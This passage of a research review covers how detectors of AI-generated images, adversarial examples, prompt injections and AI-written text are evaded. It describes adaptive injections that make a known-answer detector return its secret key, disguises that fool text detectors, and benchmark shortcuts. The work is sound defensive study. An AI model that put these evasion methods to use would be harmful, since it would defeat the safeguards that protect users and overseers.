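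Reversing the rule at noise level 0.05 would raise the AUROC for Stable Diffusion from 0.405 to 0.595 but lower it for BigGAN from 0.933 to 0.067. The defender would need to know which generator made an image to decide which way to read the score. Someone who wants to pass off a fake can choose the generator, and so can choose which way the score points without altering the image.

The pooled AUROC over all seven generators was 0.691 at that noise level, even though two of them were below chance. Zhou and Wang therefore recommend reporting results for each generator and checking the direction of a score on each family of generators before using it. This advice is sensible, but the check cannot cover generators that appear later.

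The result also depends on which of the vision model's successive processing layers is used. The table uses the last layer. With a middle layer at noise level 0.05, the AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.480 for VQDM and rose to 0.517 for Stable Diffusion. Huang and colleagues also tested RIGID, and in their setup it stayed above chance on both generators for which the signal inverted in the audit, at 0.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.64 for Wukong. The two results are compatible if the signal's direction depends on the settings.

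Huang and colleagues' own method blurs the image instead of adding noise, and uses labelled examples to find the layer where real and generated images differ most in the expected direction. It scored 0.93 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.80 on Wukong. With the same layer, it scored 0.89 on a second collection with images from 4,803 generator models, where RIGID scored 0.64. This search avoids layers where the score points the wrong way on the labelled examples, but nobody in these experiments altered images to defeat it.

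### Averaging scores and compressing files

If one score fails on some generators, one remedy is to average it with another that works on them. Zhou and Wang tried this with a reconstruction score. To compute it, they pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and measure the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder tends to rebuild generated images more accurately than photos, so a small difference suggests that the image was generated.

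The two scores work better on different image generators. In one comparison, the reconstruction score had an AUROC of 0.80 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the noise score had 0.40, but on VQDM the noise score had 0.83 and the reconstruction score 0.69. Averaging the two gave 0.829 overall, slightly below the 0.835 of the reconstruction score alone, and averaging four scores gave 0.782.

Zhou and Wang attribute the result to averaging in scores that point the wrong way. Suppose the reconstruction score puts a Stable Diffusion image 0.8 standard deviations towards "fake" and the noise score puts it 0.4 towards "real". The average is only 0.2 towards "fake", because the noise score partly cancels the correct reconstruction score. This must happen for the inverted generators, but it may not account for the whole result. The loss from averaging two scores was tiny, and the set of four included a control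 score that was close to chance on every generator and would have diluted the average anyway.

File formats further complicated the audit. The dataset's real photos were JPEGs, which discard fine detail, and its fakes were PNGs, which keep it, a shortcut like those in the previous section. When Zhou and Wang compressed all the images heavily, the AUROC of one version of the reconstruction score rose from 0.740 to 0.762, as if compression helped detection. When they repeated the test after giving every image the same initial JPEG compression, the rise was half as large, and nearly all of it came from BigGAN. The inversions remained, with AUROCs of 0.400 for Stable Diffusion and 0.436 for Wukong, so the file formats had not caused them.

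A model fitted to labelled examples can do better than a plain average, because it can give a negative weight to a score that points the wrong way. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, used this approach to look for fake images altered to fool deepfake detectors. They cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed, which gave 24 signals. The individual signals they list had AUROCs between 0.338 and 0.761, but a logistic regression on all 24 reached 0.971.

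The combination of 24 signals then failed on ordinary compressed images, because JPEG compression changed the signals in almost the same way as an attack did. A similar model using the same signals had a false positive rate of 87% on the most heavily compressed images in a large test set and 7% on the least compressed.

Kim and colleagues next tried a distance score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of typical real and fake images. They expected attacked images to be outliers. On two detectors, the AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from heavily compressed real ones was 0.022 and 0.010, because the compressed images were the bigger outliers. Against all the other images together, it was 0.515 and 0.427. The attacked images must therefore have scored above many of the uncompressed images and below nearly all of the compressed ones. Neither reversing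 the rule nor flagging both extremes would help detect attacks that score in the middle of the benign range.

A later version combined distances from five layers and was perfect in a pilot with 100 images of each kind. On the full test set, it detected none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images. The reference data had become much more varied, which changed the scale of all the distances. The team tried five repairs, including reversing the rule, but none detected more than 4.4% of the attacks.

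### Attacks that look more stable than clean images

An attacker can invert a score without knowing that anyone uses it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked 14 small image classifiers with a standard method that changes each pixel slightly to produce a wrong label. The attack made the classifiers very confident in the wrong label, so using low confidence to detect attacked images worked worse than chance. The AUROC was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 when each pixel could change by up to 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255, respectively.

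The main subject of the study is a different signal, perturbation consistency. It applies six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur, and checks whether the classifier's answer survives:

consistency = ½ × (share of labels kept) + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

Here, a low consistency score suggests an attack. The score detected the same three attacks with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, where confidence had failed. However, these attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

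Kalita and Singh then designed an adaptive attack on four of the classifiers. It searches for an image that gets the wrong label and keeps that label under the six changes. A stability weight sets how much keeping the label counts in the search.

| Largest pixel change | Stability weight | Attack success rate | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
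| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest stability weight, the signal is almost completely inverted because the attacked images are more stable than clean ones. But most of the attacks also stop working, with more than nine in ten attacked images keeping their original label. The AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.05 compare clean images with all attacked images, so they mainly reflect failed attacks.

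The overall AUROC is an average over successful and failed attacks, weighted by how common each is. At the smaller pixel change, 6% of attacks succeeded. Even if the detector had ranked every one of them above every clean image, they would have added only 0.06 to the overall AUROC of 0.09, so the AUROC for successful attacks could be anything from 0 to 1. At the larger change, 9% succeeded and the overall AUROC was 0.05, so the AUROC for successful attacks could be at most about 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. Rounding makes this limit approximate, but it suggests that the few attacks that worked were also hard to detect.

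Whether a 9% success rate is good enough for an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can submit as many images as they like may accept it, but one with a single chance would probably prefer the middle setting, where 70% or 86% of attacks changed the label and the AUROC was 0.67.

A two-sided rule, which also flags suspiciously stable images, would catch many of the attacked images made with a weight of 5, but it could miss those made with a smaller weight. The AUROC falls from 0.67 at a weight of 1 to below 0.1 at a weight of 5, so it is presumably close to 0.5 at some weight in between, with the attacked images mixed in among the clean ones. The attack's success rate there would lie between the rates at weights of 1 and 5, but Kalita and Singh did not measure it. They tested only one form of adaptive attack and do not claim that the trade-off would hold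 against a stronger one.

Reconstruction scores are easier to push the wrong way. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, altered generated images so that autoencoders would rebuild them less accurately, as they do with photos. They tested three detectors on 300 generated images and 100 real ones. Once each pixel could change by three or four steps out of 255, the AUROC fell to 0.5 or below. (An attacker may also want the opposite error, for instance by forging a watermark so that a genuine photo seems AI-generated.)

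The attack needed only an autoencoder, which is public for open-source generators, and the knowledge that detectors treat low reconstruction error as a sign of a fake. It did not use the detectors themselves. Images altered against one autoencoder usually fooled detectors that used another. Unlike the consistency attack, this one has no obvious conflict between fooling detectors and keeping the fake useful, since a fake photo is just as useful to a forger when an autoencoder rebuilds it badly.

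One of the three detectors has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can restore the compressed version of the image. This score performed near chance on unaltered Midjourney images. It became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, because the changes pushed the images away from anything the model handles well. Adding it recovered a good part of the lost performance against one version of the attack and much less against the other. A second score can therefore catch an attacker who alters an image too much while trying to fool the first. Demchenko and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at both scores, so their result is not evidence that the pair would withstand an adaptive attacker.

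### Known-answer detection

In all these cases the attacker changes a number that the detector measures. In known-answer detection, a method for finding prompt injections, the untrusted text can give the detector its answer directly.

The method tests untrusted text on a language model. The detector instructs the model to repeat a random string, the secret key, and ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text. If the model returns the key, the text has not diverted it from the instruction, and the detector labels the text clean. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed an instruction hidden in the text, and the detector flags the text. Only text that passes goes to the separate model that performs the actual task.

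Known-answer detection uses a language model's vulnerability to injections as a signal, so a more vulnerable model should give a stronger signal. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the detection model to be more vulnerable. They framed the training as a game, alternately searching for injections that evade the current detection model but still mislead the working model, and retraining the detection model to catch them. The resulting detector, also called DataSentinel, flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks, compared with up to 21% for known-answer detection without fine-tuning.

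Liu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows everything about the detector except the key. A random key is almost impossible to guess, but an injection can get the model to return it, because the key is in the same prompt as the untrusted text. The detector reads only the model's output, so it cannot distinguish a key returned on the detector's instruction from one returned on the attacker's.

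*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the flaw using two probabilities. When the text contains an injection, p is the probability that the detection model follows the detector's instruction, and q is the probability that it follows the injection.

share of ordinary injections missed = p

share of adaptive injections missed = p + q

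The detector misses an ordinary injection only if the model ignores it and follows the detector's instruction to return the key. An adaptive injection also leads the model to return the key, so the detector misses it whichever instruction the model follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows the detector's instruction 20% of the time, follows the injection 50% of the time and otherwise produces something else. The detector then misses 20% of ordinary injections and 70% of adaptive ones. Fine-tuning the model to follow injections more reliably changes the first two probabilities to 2% and 95%. The detector now misses only 2% of ordinary injections but 97% of adaptive ones, because the model has also become more likely to follow injections that lead it to return the key.

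Choudhary and colleagues tested this on DataSentinel with a handwritten attack that needed no access to the model's weights. They first tried it with 500 different keys, and in 94.8% of cases the detection model returned both the key and a marker word showing that it had followed the injection. They then used the attack to inject seven kinds of task. DataSentinel caught 1.3% to 12.7% of the attacks for six of them. It caught 53.5% for the seventh, text summarisation, probably because its training had used that task.

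The attack must also make the model behind the detector carry out the injected task instead of returning a key. The highest success rate was 88.8%, for a sentiment-classification task given to Claude 4 Sonnet. Without a detector it would have been 93.8%, so DataSentinel stopped very little.

Choudhary and colleagues also compared DataSentinel with its base model, Mistral-7B. The ranges cover the seven tasks. The "existing attack" is one that DataSentinel's designers had already considered.

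| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs flagged | 79% to 100% | 0% to 1% |
| Existing attack missed | 0.8% to 8.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive attack missed | 4.5% to 11.7% | 46.5% to 98.7% |

In the last row, the original model caught the adaptive attack only because it flagged nearly everything, including at least 79% of clean inputs. It probably failed to repeat the key most of the time, whatever text came after the instruction. For a detector that gives only a yes or no, the AUROC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2. For the hate-speech task this is about 0.54 before fine-tuning and 0.51 after, so both versions were close to chance against the adaptive attack. The comparison supports the claim that fine-tuning made the model more likely to obey the attack, but it doesn't show that the original model was a better detector.

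An AUROC of 0.51 means the signal has disappeared rather than reversed, because DataSentinel returns the key for both attacks and clean text. The reversal is in the effect of the model's tendency to follow instructions, which exposes ordinary injections but lets adaptive ones through.

Choudhary and colleagues consider several repairs and argue that none removes the flaw, though they did not test them. Training on adaptive injections would help against the ones in the training set, but attackers can rephrase them in countless ways. The training would also have conflicting goals, since the model must obey injections in general but disobey those that ask for the key. Hiding the wording of the detector's instruction would not be enough either, because an injection can still make a model behave differently when it is being tested than when it is doing real work.

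A third repair is to check every passage of the text separately, since one may contain an ordinary injection without the part that returns the key. A text of 1,000 words has 500,500 continuous passages, and the attacker may not have left an ordinary injection in any of them. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector must not depend on its model obeying the text it is checking. That would leave a model that only judges whether the text contains an injection, much like the prompt guards that reacted to trigger words.

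## Why does protection against one kind of attack fail against another?

Fine-tuning DataSentinel stopped one existing attack completely and exposed the detector to an adaptive one. Classifiers trained to resist altered images can fail in a similar way. The failure is easier to measure with images because researchers can define mathematically which changes the attacker may make.

### Threat models as sets of allowed changes

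To train or test a classifier against an attack, a defender represents the threat model as a set Δ of allowed changes to an input. If an input is a list of numbers x, the attacker may submit x + δ for any δ in Δ. The classifier is robust at x if it labels all of these inputs correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which it is robust.

The usual choice of Δ is a norm ball, which contains every change up to a set size ε:

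Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes to all features, ignoring signs. If an attacker changes one feature by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ∞ size is 4, the ℓ2 size is 5 and the ℓ1 size is 7.

Suppose malicious programs score 4 on feature A and 2 on feature B, and benign programs score 0 on both. One detector flags programs with A above 2, and another flags programs with A + B above 3. Both thresholds are halfway between the malicious and benign scores.

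| Detector | No change | Both features lowered by 1.8 | Only A lowered by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags A above 2 | 4, caught | 2.2, caught | 1.5, missed |
| Flags A + B above 3 | 6, caught | 2.4, missed | 3.5, caught |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.8 does the most damage by lowering both features by 1.8, and one with an ℓ1 budget of 2.5 does the most damage by lowering A by 2.5. The detector that uses only A withstands moderate changes to every feature but fails against a large change to one, even though the second attack changes the features less in total (2.5 instead of 3.6).

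The detector that adds the features has the opposite weakness: it withstands the ℓ1 attack but fails against the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget at once, so each extra feature gives the attacker another way to shift the detector's score. An ℓ1 attacker has a single budget for all the features, so the score is harder to shift when the detector spreads its weight across them. No other weighted sum with a halfway threshold withstands both attacks, because B's weight would have to be less than a quarter of A's to withstand the ℓ∞ attack and more than half of A's to withstand the ℓ1 attack.

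Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy spam filter was vulnerable to concentrated changes because some of its weights were so large that nine well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it.

### Classifiers trained for one size or type of change

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained networks against ℓ∞ changes of different sizes and tested each network at every size. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks generated against it during training. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with the size of each change in units of 1/255.

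| Trained at size | Unaltered | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 4 | Tested at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu's conclusion that robustness learned at one size generalises poorly to other sizes holds for a network trained on small changes and tested on large ones, but much less for one trained on large changes and tested on small ones. The changes allowed at a larger size include all those allowed at smaller sizes, and the network trained at size 8 was within 7 percentage points of the best network at every smaller attack size. Its largest loss was on unaltered pictures, where it lost 11 points.

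The proposed remedy is a single network that takes the attack size as an extra input. It beat all five networks on altered pictures in this test. However, a larger version scored only 21.8% on a harder set of pictures at size 8, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that size. A defender would also have to guess the attack size, because the attacker chooses it.

The sets of changes allowed by different types of attack usually don't contain one another, so training against larger changes of one type doesn't fully protect against another. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A common ℓ∞ limit, 8/255, lets the attacker change every value by up to about 3% of its range. A common ℓ1 limit, 12, lets the attacker change 12 values from one extreme to the other, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

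*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for testing robustness, gives a rough estimate of the loss. Across ten classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes, robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several attack types and 23.5 points lower for the worst type. The figures are uncertain because the paper lists several attack sizes per type without stating which ones the averages cover, and it gives 23.5 points as both the ten-model average and the gap for a single model.

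There is also evidence that robustness to one kind of attack often carries over to others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 1,440 training configurations across six image datasets, all trained against ℓ∞ changes. On two of the six datasets, the best classifier was over 80% accurate on unaltered images, on all three norms and on ordinary corruptions such as blur. Classifiers that ranked high on one type of change also tended to rank high on the others, with an average correlation of about 0.8 (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). This average uses absolute values, so any negative correlations would raise it too. A classifier can also rank high with low accuracy if the others are worse.

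A defence can fail against an attack that differs only slightly from the kind it was designed to resist. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) took the changes a weak standard attack would make to a picture and transformed them slightly before adding them. The altered attack compromised models that had withstood much stronger attacks.

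### Training for several types at once

Defenders can try to fix this by training against every type of attack they can think of. Researchers measure the result by union accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under all the attack types. If a classifier withstands ℓ1 attacks on 40 of 100 pictures and ℓ∞ attacks on 40, its union accuracy can range from 0% to 40%, depending on how many pictures are in both groups.

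In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared three methods that train against all three norms. MSD trains one network on the strongest of the three attacks for each picture. ERMC searches for a good compromise on a path between networks trained for different norms. Robust CurveMoE, their own method, takes several specialised parts from such a path, and the network selects among them for each picture. The table shows each method's accuracy on small pictures in 100 classes.

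| Method | Unaltered | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| MSD | 54.7% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 17.6% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% |

Of the two older methods, MSD is 7 points better than ERMC against ℓ1 attacks and slightly worse on everything else. Robust CurveMoE improves on both in every column, so part of this trade-off comes from the training method. Its union accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the better of the two, but still below 20%, because union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the worst single attack type.

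An attacker can also target how a specialised network chooses which part handles a picture. An ℓ∞ attacker might alter a picture so that the network sends it to a part that resists only ℓ1 changes. Zhang and Wang therefore excluded parts that did badly on any of the three norms, which limits how specialised the parts can be.

The conflicts multiply with more attack types. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 types, including fog, blur and distorted shapes. They started with a network trained against ℓ∞ changes, briefly trained it further on one type at a time, and measured its robustness to the others. Further training on norm-ball attacks improved robustness to most of the other types, but training on most of those types reduced robustness to norm-ball attacks. Across all pairs of attack types, the gains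 and losses summed to −35.5 percentage points, a small average loss per pair, so the further training did more harm than good overall.

One explanation is that training against each attack type pulls the network's weights in a different direction. A small step that helps against one type may also help against another if the two directions are similar. A large step can overshoot and lose robustness the network had already learned. The training method proposed with this explanation switches often between attack types and favours those that have recently reduced errors without increasing errors on the others.

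### When robust training favours shortcuts

Adversarial training might be expected to discourage shortcuts, since attackers exploit them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, identified conditions under which it does the opposite. They analysed a linear model with "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" ones, which are merely correlated with it. For normally distributed data, adversarial training minimises

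(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖\*)²

Here σ² is the model's average squared error on unaltered data, and θ is its list of weights. The term ‖θ‖\* is the furthest an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction. Ignoring signs, this is the largest weight for an ℓ1 attacker and the sum of all the weights for an ℓ∞ attacker.

Suppose feature B in the two-feature example is a shortcut. Against an ℓ1 attacker, moving some weight from A to B makes the largest weight smaller, so training favours the shortcut. Training against ℓ2 attacks favours it too. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, spreading the weight doesn't help unless the shortcut varies on a larger scale than the core features. If malicious programs scored 10 on B instead of 2, a detector using B alone would withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 5, compared with 2 for a detector using A alone. Training would then favour the shortcut against an ℓ∞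 attacker as well.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. The fall was larger than for a normally trained network in nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The largest relative fall they highlight was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after normal training. In a second test, with birds on land or water backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models relied more on the background than a normally trained network did.

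The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training, where five or six out of ten is about what chance would give. The 20 models also use only two network designs, which are related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides only indirect evidence. It found that image classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes still don't categorise pictures as people do, which could have many causes besides backgrounds.

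A shortcut that a detector relies on may look safe under the assumed threat model but be easy to change in practice. For example, a norm ball might allow only a slight change to a picture's background, but a forger can replace the whole background.

### Weaknesses that similar defences share

If defenders train for the same norm ball, an attack on one defence may also work on others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* using purifiers, which are meant to remove an attacker's changes from a picture before it reaches a classifier. They designed attacks against one purifier and tried them on eight others, ranging from simple blurring to generative models.

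The attacks succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time, averaging 79%. (The headline average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier.) An ordinary attack that ignored purifiers succeeded only 16% of the time. However, every purifier passed its output to the same classifier, which the attacker had full access to. The experiment is good evidence that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection, but a defender who also keeps the classifier secret may do better.

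The success of attacks on DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, also depended on which purifier they were designed against. Attacks designed against a simple averaging filter succeeded only 7% of the time, while those designed against another diffusion-based purifier succeeded 64% of the time.

The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits its results much less well for adversarially trained classifiers. Attackers with full access to one of these classifiers succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, but the same attacks succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average against other adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks developed on a normally trained network succeeded just 0.4% of the time against an adversarially trained one of the same design, so adversarially trained classifiers do share some weakness.

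Attackers can also use robust models to design attacks on ordinary ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers and found that attacks designed against adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks designed against standard models. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, attacks designed on a robust network fooled normally trained ones 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for attacks designed on a normally trained network. The researchers warn that changes this large may succeed partly because they degrade the image.

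Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not study detectors, but they expect them to behave like ordinary classifiers and not to share weaknesses in the same way. However, Demchenko and colleagues' attack on reconstruction scores usually carried over from one autoencoder to another, which suggests that detectors do share weaknesses, at least when they use the same signal.

### Detectors of AI-written text

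A contest on detecting AI-written text shows how training against known attacks can change which new attacks succeed. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the contest's "builder–breaker" format, in which some teams build detectors and others submit texts meant to evade them. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the University of Technology Sydney entries, which took the top five places among the breakers.

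The winning method in 2025 translated a text into another language and back. On texts by Claude Opus, it fooled one strong detector 99% of the time. Galat and Rizoiu then trained a detector on texts disguised by this and similar methods, and the translation method's success rate fell to 2.5%. They next tried new disguises. The table shows how often each one worked on detectors trained without disguised texts, on a retrained detector, and on a version also trained on human prose from before 1919.

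| Style of the disguised text | No disguised texts in training | Retrained on 2025 disguises | Retrained, with old prose added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 20th-century, modelled on a sample paragraph | 19% | 80% | 85% |
| Early 20th-century, no sample | 5% | 64% | 66% |
| W. G. Sebald | 9% | 75% | 80% |
| Jorge Luis Borges | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| Stripped-down language | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The retrained detector caught every stripped-down text but was much worse than the other detectors at catching old-fashioned ones. No disguise in the table worked well on both kinds of detector, but a later one, a stream-of-consciousness narrative, fooled the detectors trained without disguised texts at least 97% of the time and the retrained detector with old prose 65% of the time.

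Galat and Rizoiu had predicted that adding old prose to the detector's training data would cut the success rate of the best old-fashioned disguise to 20% or less, but the rate rose to 85%. This is probably because they added only old prose written by people, and no machine-written imitations of it, so the detector could treat an old-fashioned style as a sign of a human author. Training on the imitations as well would be a fairer test of whether retraining can stop this attack. The experiments also used only 20 topics and tested the new disguises on texts from only one language model.

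Galat and Rizoiu also had the language model imitate the human texts in the detectors' training data. This fooled a detector without the retraining 70% of the time, but the two retrained detectors at most 0.6% of the time. The retrained detectors had been trained on many texts by the same language model, so they may have learned subtler signs of its writing that imitation does not remove.

### Changes to a feature vector and changes to a working attack

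An essay rewritten in an old-fashioned style keeps the original's topic, and other language models judged it about as likely to be written by a human. But its wording is too different to fall within a small norm ball around the original. That difference doesn't matter to the attacker as long as the new text still serves its purpose.

In general, a detector computes features φ(z) from an object z, such as an email or a program. The threat model should therefore contain

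{φ(z′) : z′ is a working attack that the attacker can make from z}

A norm ball around φ(z) can include points that no working attack produces and leave out points that an attacker can easily reach. The spam filter in the first worked example, for instance, records each word only as present (1) or absent (0). An ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1 therefore contains no other message, and one with a radius of 1 contains every possible message.

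An ℓ1 ball makes more sense for this filter, because its radius is the maximum number of words the attacker can add or remove. Lowd and Meek measured attacks in nearly the same way. But a ball with a radius of 20 includes messages with "prize" removed, which may ruin a prize scam, and excludes messages with 21 added words, although adding one more invisible word takes the scammer almost no effort.

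An attacker who modifies a program faces further constraints. Suppose a malware detector records a program's file size, the number of outside functions it lists, and whether it connects to the internet. The attacker can list extra functions that the program never uses, but removing one that it does use may stop it from working. Listing more functions also makes the file larger, so the attacker cannot choose the two features independently. The internet feature is either yes or no, so a change of 0.3 to it doesn't correspond to any program.

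Testing a detector against changes to its feature vector can make it look either weaker or stronger than it is. An attack on the feature vector may succeed even though nobody could build a program with those features, and training against such attacks can reduce accuracy for no benefit. A detector that withstands every small change to the vector may still miss a program that the attacker rewrote from scratch.

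### Are norm balls still useful?

Norm balls define a precise problem on which researchers can compare defences. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard with evaluations of more than 120 models, uses ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls for this purpose because earlier evaluations often contained errors that made defences look too strong. A small ball is also a reasonable threat model for an attacker who needs a picture to look unchanged. A classifier that fails on changes nobody can see has a real flaw, which attackers with more freedom can also exploit.

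Passing a norm-ball test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because most attackers in this report don't need to keep their input numerically close to an original. A spammer can add a page of text, and a forger can choose another image generator. For detectors of spam, malware and AI-written text, norm-ball results seem to be most useful for finding flaws and a poor basis for claiming that a detector will withstand real attackers.

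Another option is to estimate the threat model from past attacks. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by what the attacker knows, wants and can change, and search for values that would explain the observed attacks. They prove that, for linear models, more than one set of values generally explains the same attacks. For example, a spammer who adds 20 words may be unable to add more, or may believe that 20 are enough.

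The estimate can still be useful. In tests, defences based on it achieved roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have given. However, the tests covered only simple models, and the defender already knew the attacker's general mathematical form. An estimate based on the 2025 text disguises would probably not have predicted the switch to early 20th-century prose.

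## Why do good test scores hide the weakness, and what does an adaptive test show?

Developers usually test a detector by training it on some of their labelled examples and measuring its accuracy on a randomly chosen set they held out. This measures in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. It predicts how the detector will do on more data of the same kind, but an attacker has no reason to supply such data.

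### A random split keeps the shortcut

Suppose the company in the invented "ignore" detector example randomly sets aside 200 of its 1,000 documents for testing. The word will appear about as often in the injections and in the ordinary documents as it does in the other 800, so the detector will again get about 94% right. A larger test set would measure that accuracy more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the detector handles reworded attacks. A random split exposes a detector that has memorised individual examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut is a pattern across many examples and so appears in both parts of the split.

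Sometimes the split between training and test data doesn't even rule out memorisation. For *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) generated injections from templates to train and test detectors. Their 2,002 test documents with ordinary injections contained only 927 different malicious instructions, and all of these overlapped with the training data, about two thirds of them word for word. The researchers therefore reported no detection scores for retrained detectors on those documents. In an earlier version of the data, the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and the benign documents had a median length of about 120 words, so a classifier could be nearly perfect by measuring length. They fixed this by inserting each attack into the middle of a benign document.

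Another shortcut appeared even after that fix. The study is mainly about injections that have no effect until the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". To catch them, the researchers retrained Prompt Guard 2, a Meta detector also used in the trigger-word tests. The benign text came from eight sources, including Wikipedia, two email archives and several chat datasets. The table shows the results after each pass through the training data.

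| | Before retraining | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all sources | 0.240 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Benign text flagged, all sources | 0.08% | 0.05% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Benign Wikipedia text flagged | 0% | 0% | 31% | 47% |
| Dormant injections caught in Wikipedia text | – | 33% | 64% | 76% |
| Ordinary injections caught in Wikipedia text | – | 25% | 60% | 80% |

A developer who kept the version with the highest F1 would choose the one from the third pass, which flags nearly half of harmless Wikipedia text. Between the first and third passes, the share of attacks caught in Wikipedia text rose by 44 percentage points for dormant injections and 55 for ordinary ones. The share of harmless Wikipedia text flagged also rose, by 47 points, so the detector had mostly started flagging more Wikipedia text of every kind. The false positive rate stayed at or below 3% on each of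 the other seven sources, so the pooled figures largely hid the problem.

PIGuard, another detector retrained on the same data, flagged 39% of harmless Wikipedia text. A third, PIShield, trains only a small linear classifier on the internal activations of a language model. After retraining, it flagged 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia text and caught every attack there, so training on this data does not always produce the shortcut. Szczepaniak and colleagues suspect that the shortcut came from how the two larger models were fine-tuned, but they did not isolate the cause.

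The document test was also a poor guide to which detector would best protect an agent. Before retraining, PIShield had the lowest accuracy of the three detectors, at 72%, and labelling every document benign would have scored 68%. But in simulated agent tasks, PIShield cut the success rate of dormant injections from 34.3% to 9.7%, while Prompt Guard 2 cut it to 22.7% and PIGuard to 31.7%. The test documents were mostly short prose or chat, whereas a detector protecting an agent reads structured tool output.

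### Rankings that change with the data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released injection detectors on tool outputs. To get outputs that were certainly benign, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted known attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the benign version.

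With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rank correlation between detection rates on these two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.28 for detection rates and 0.67 for false positive rates.

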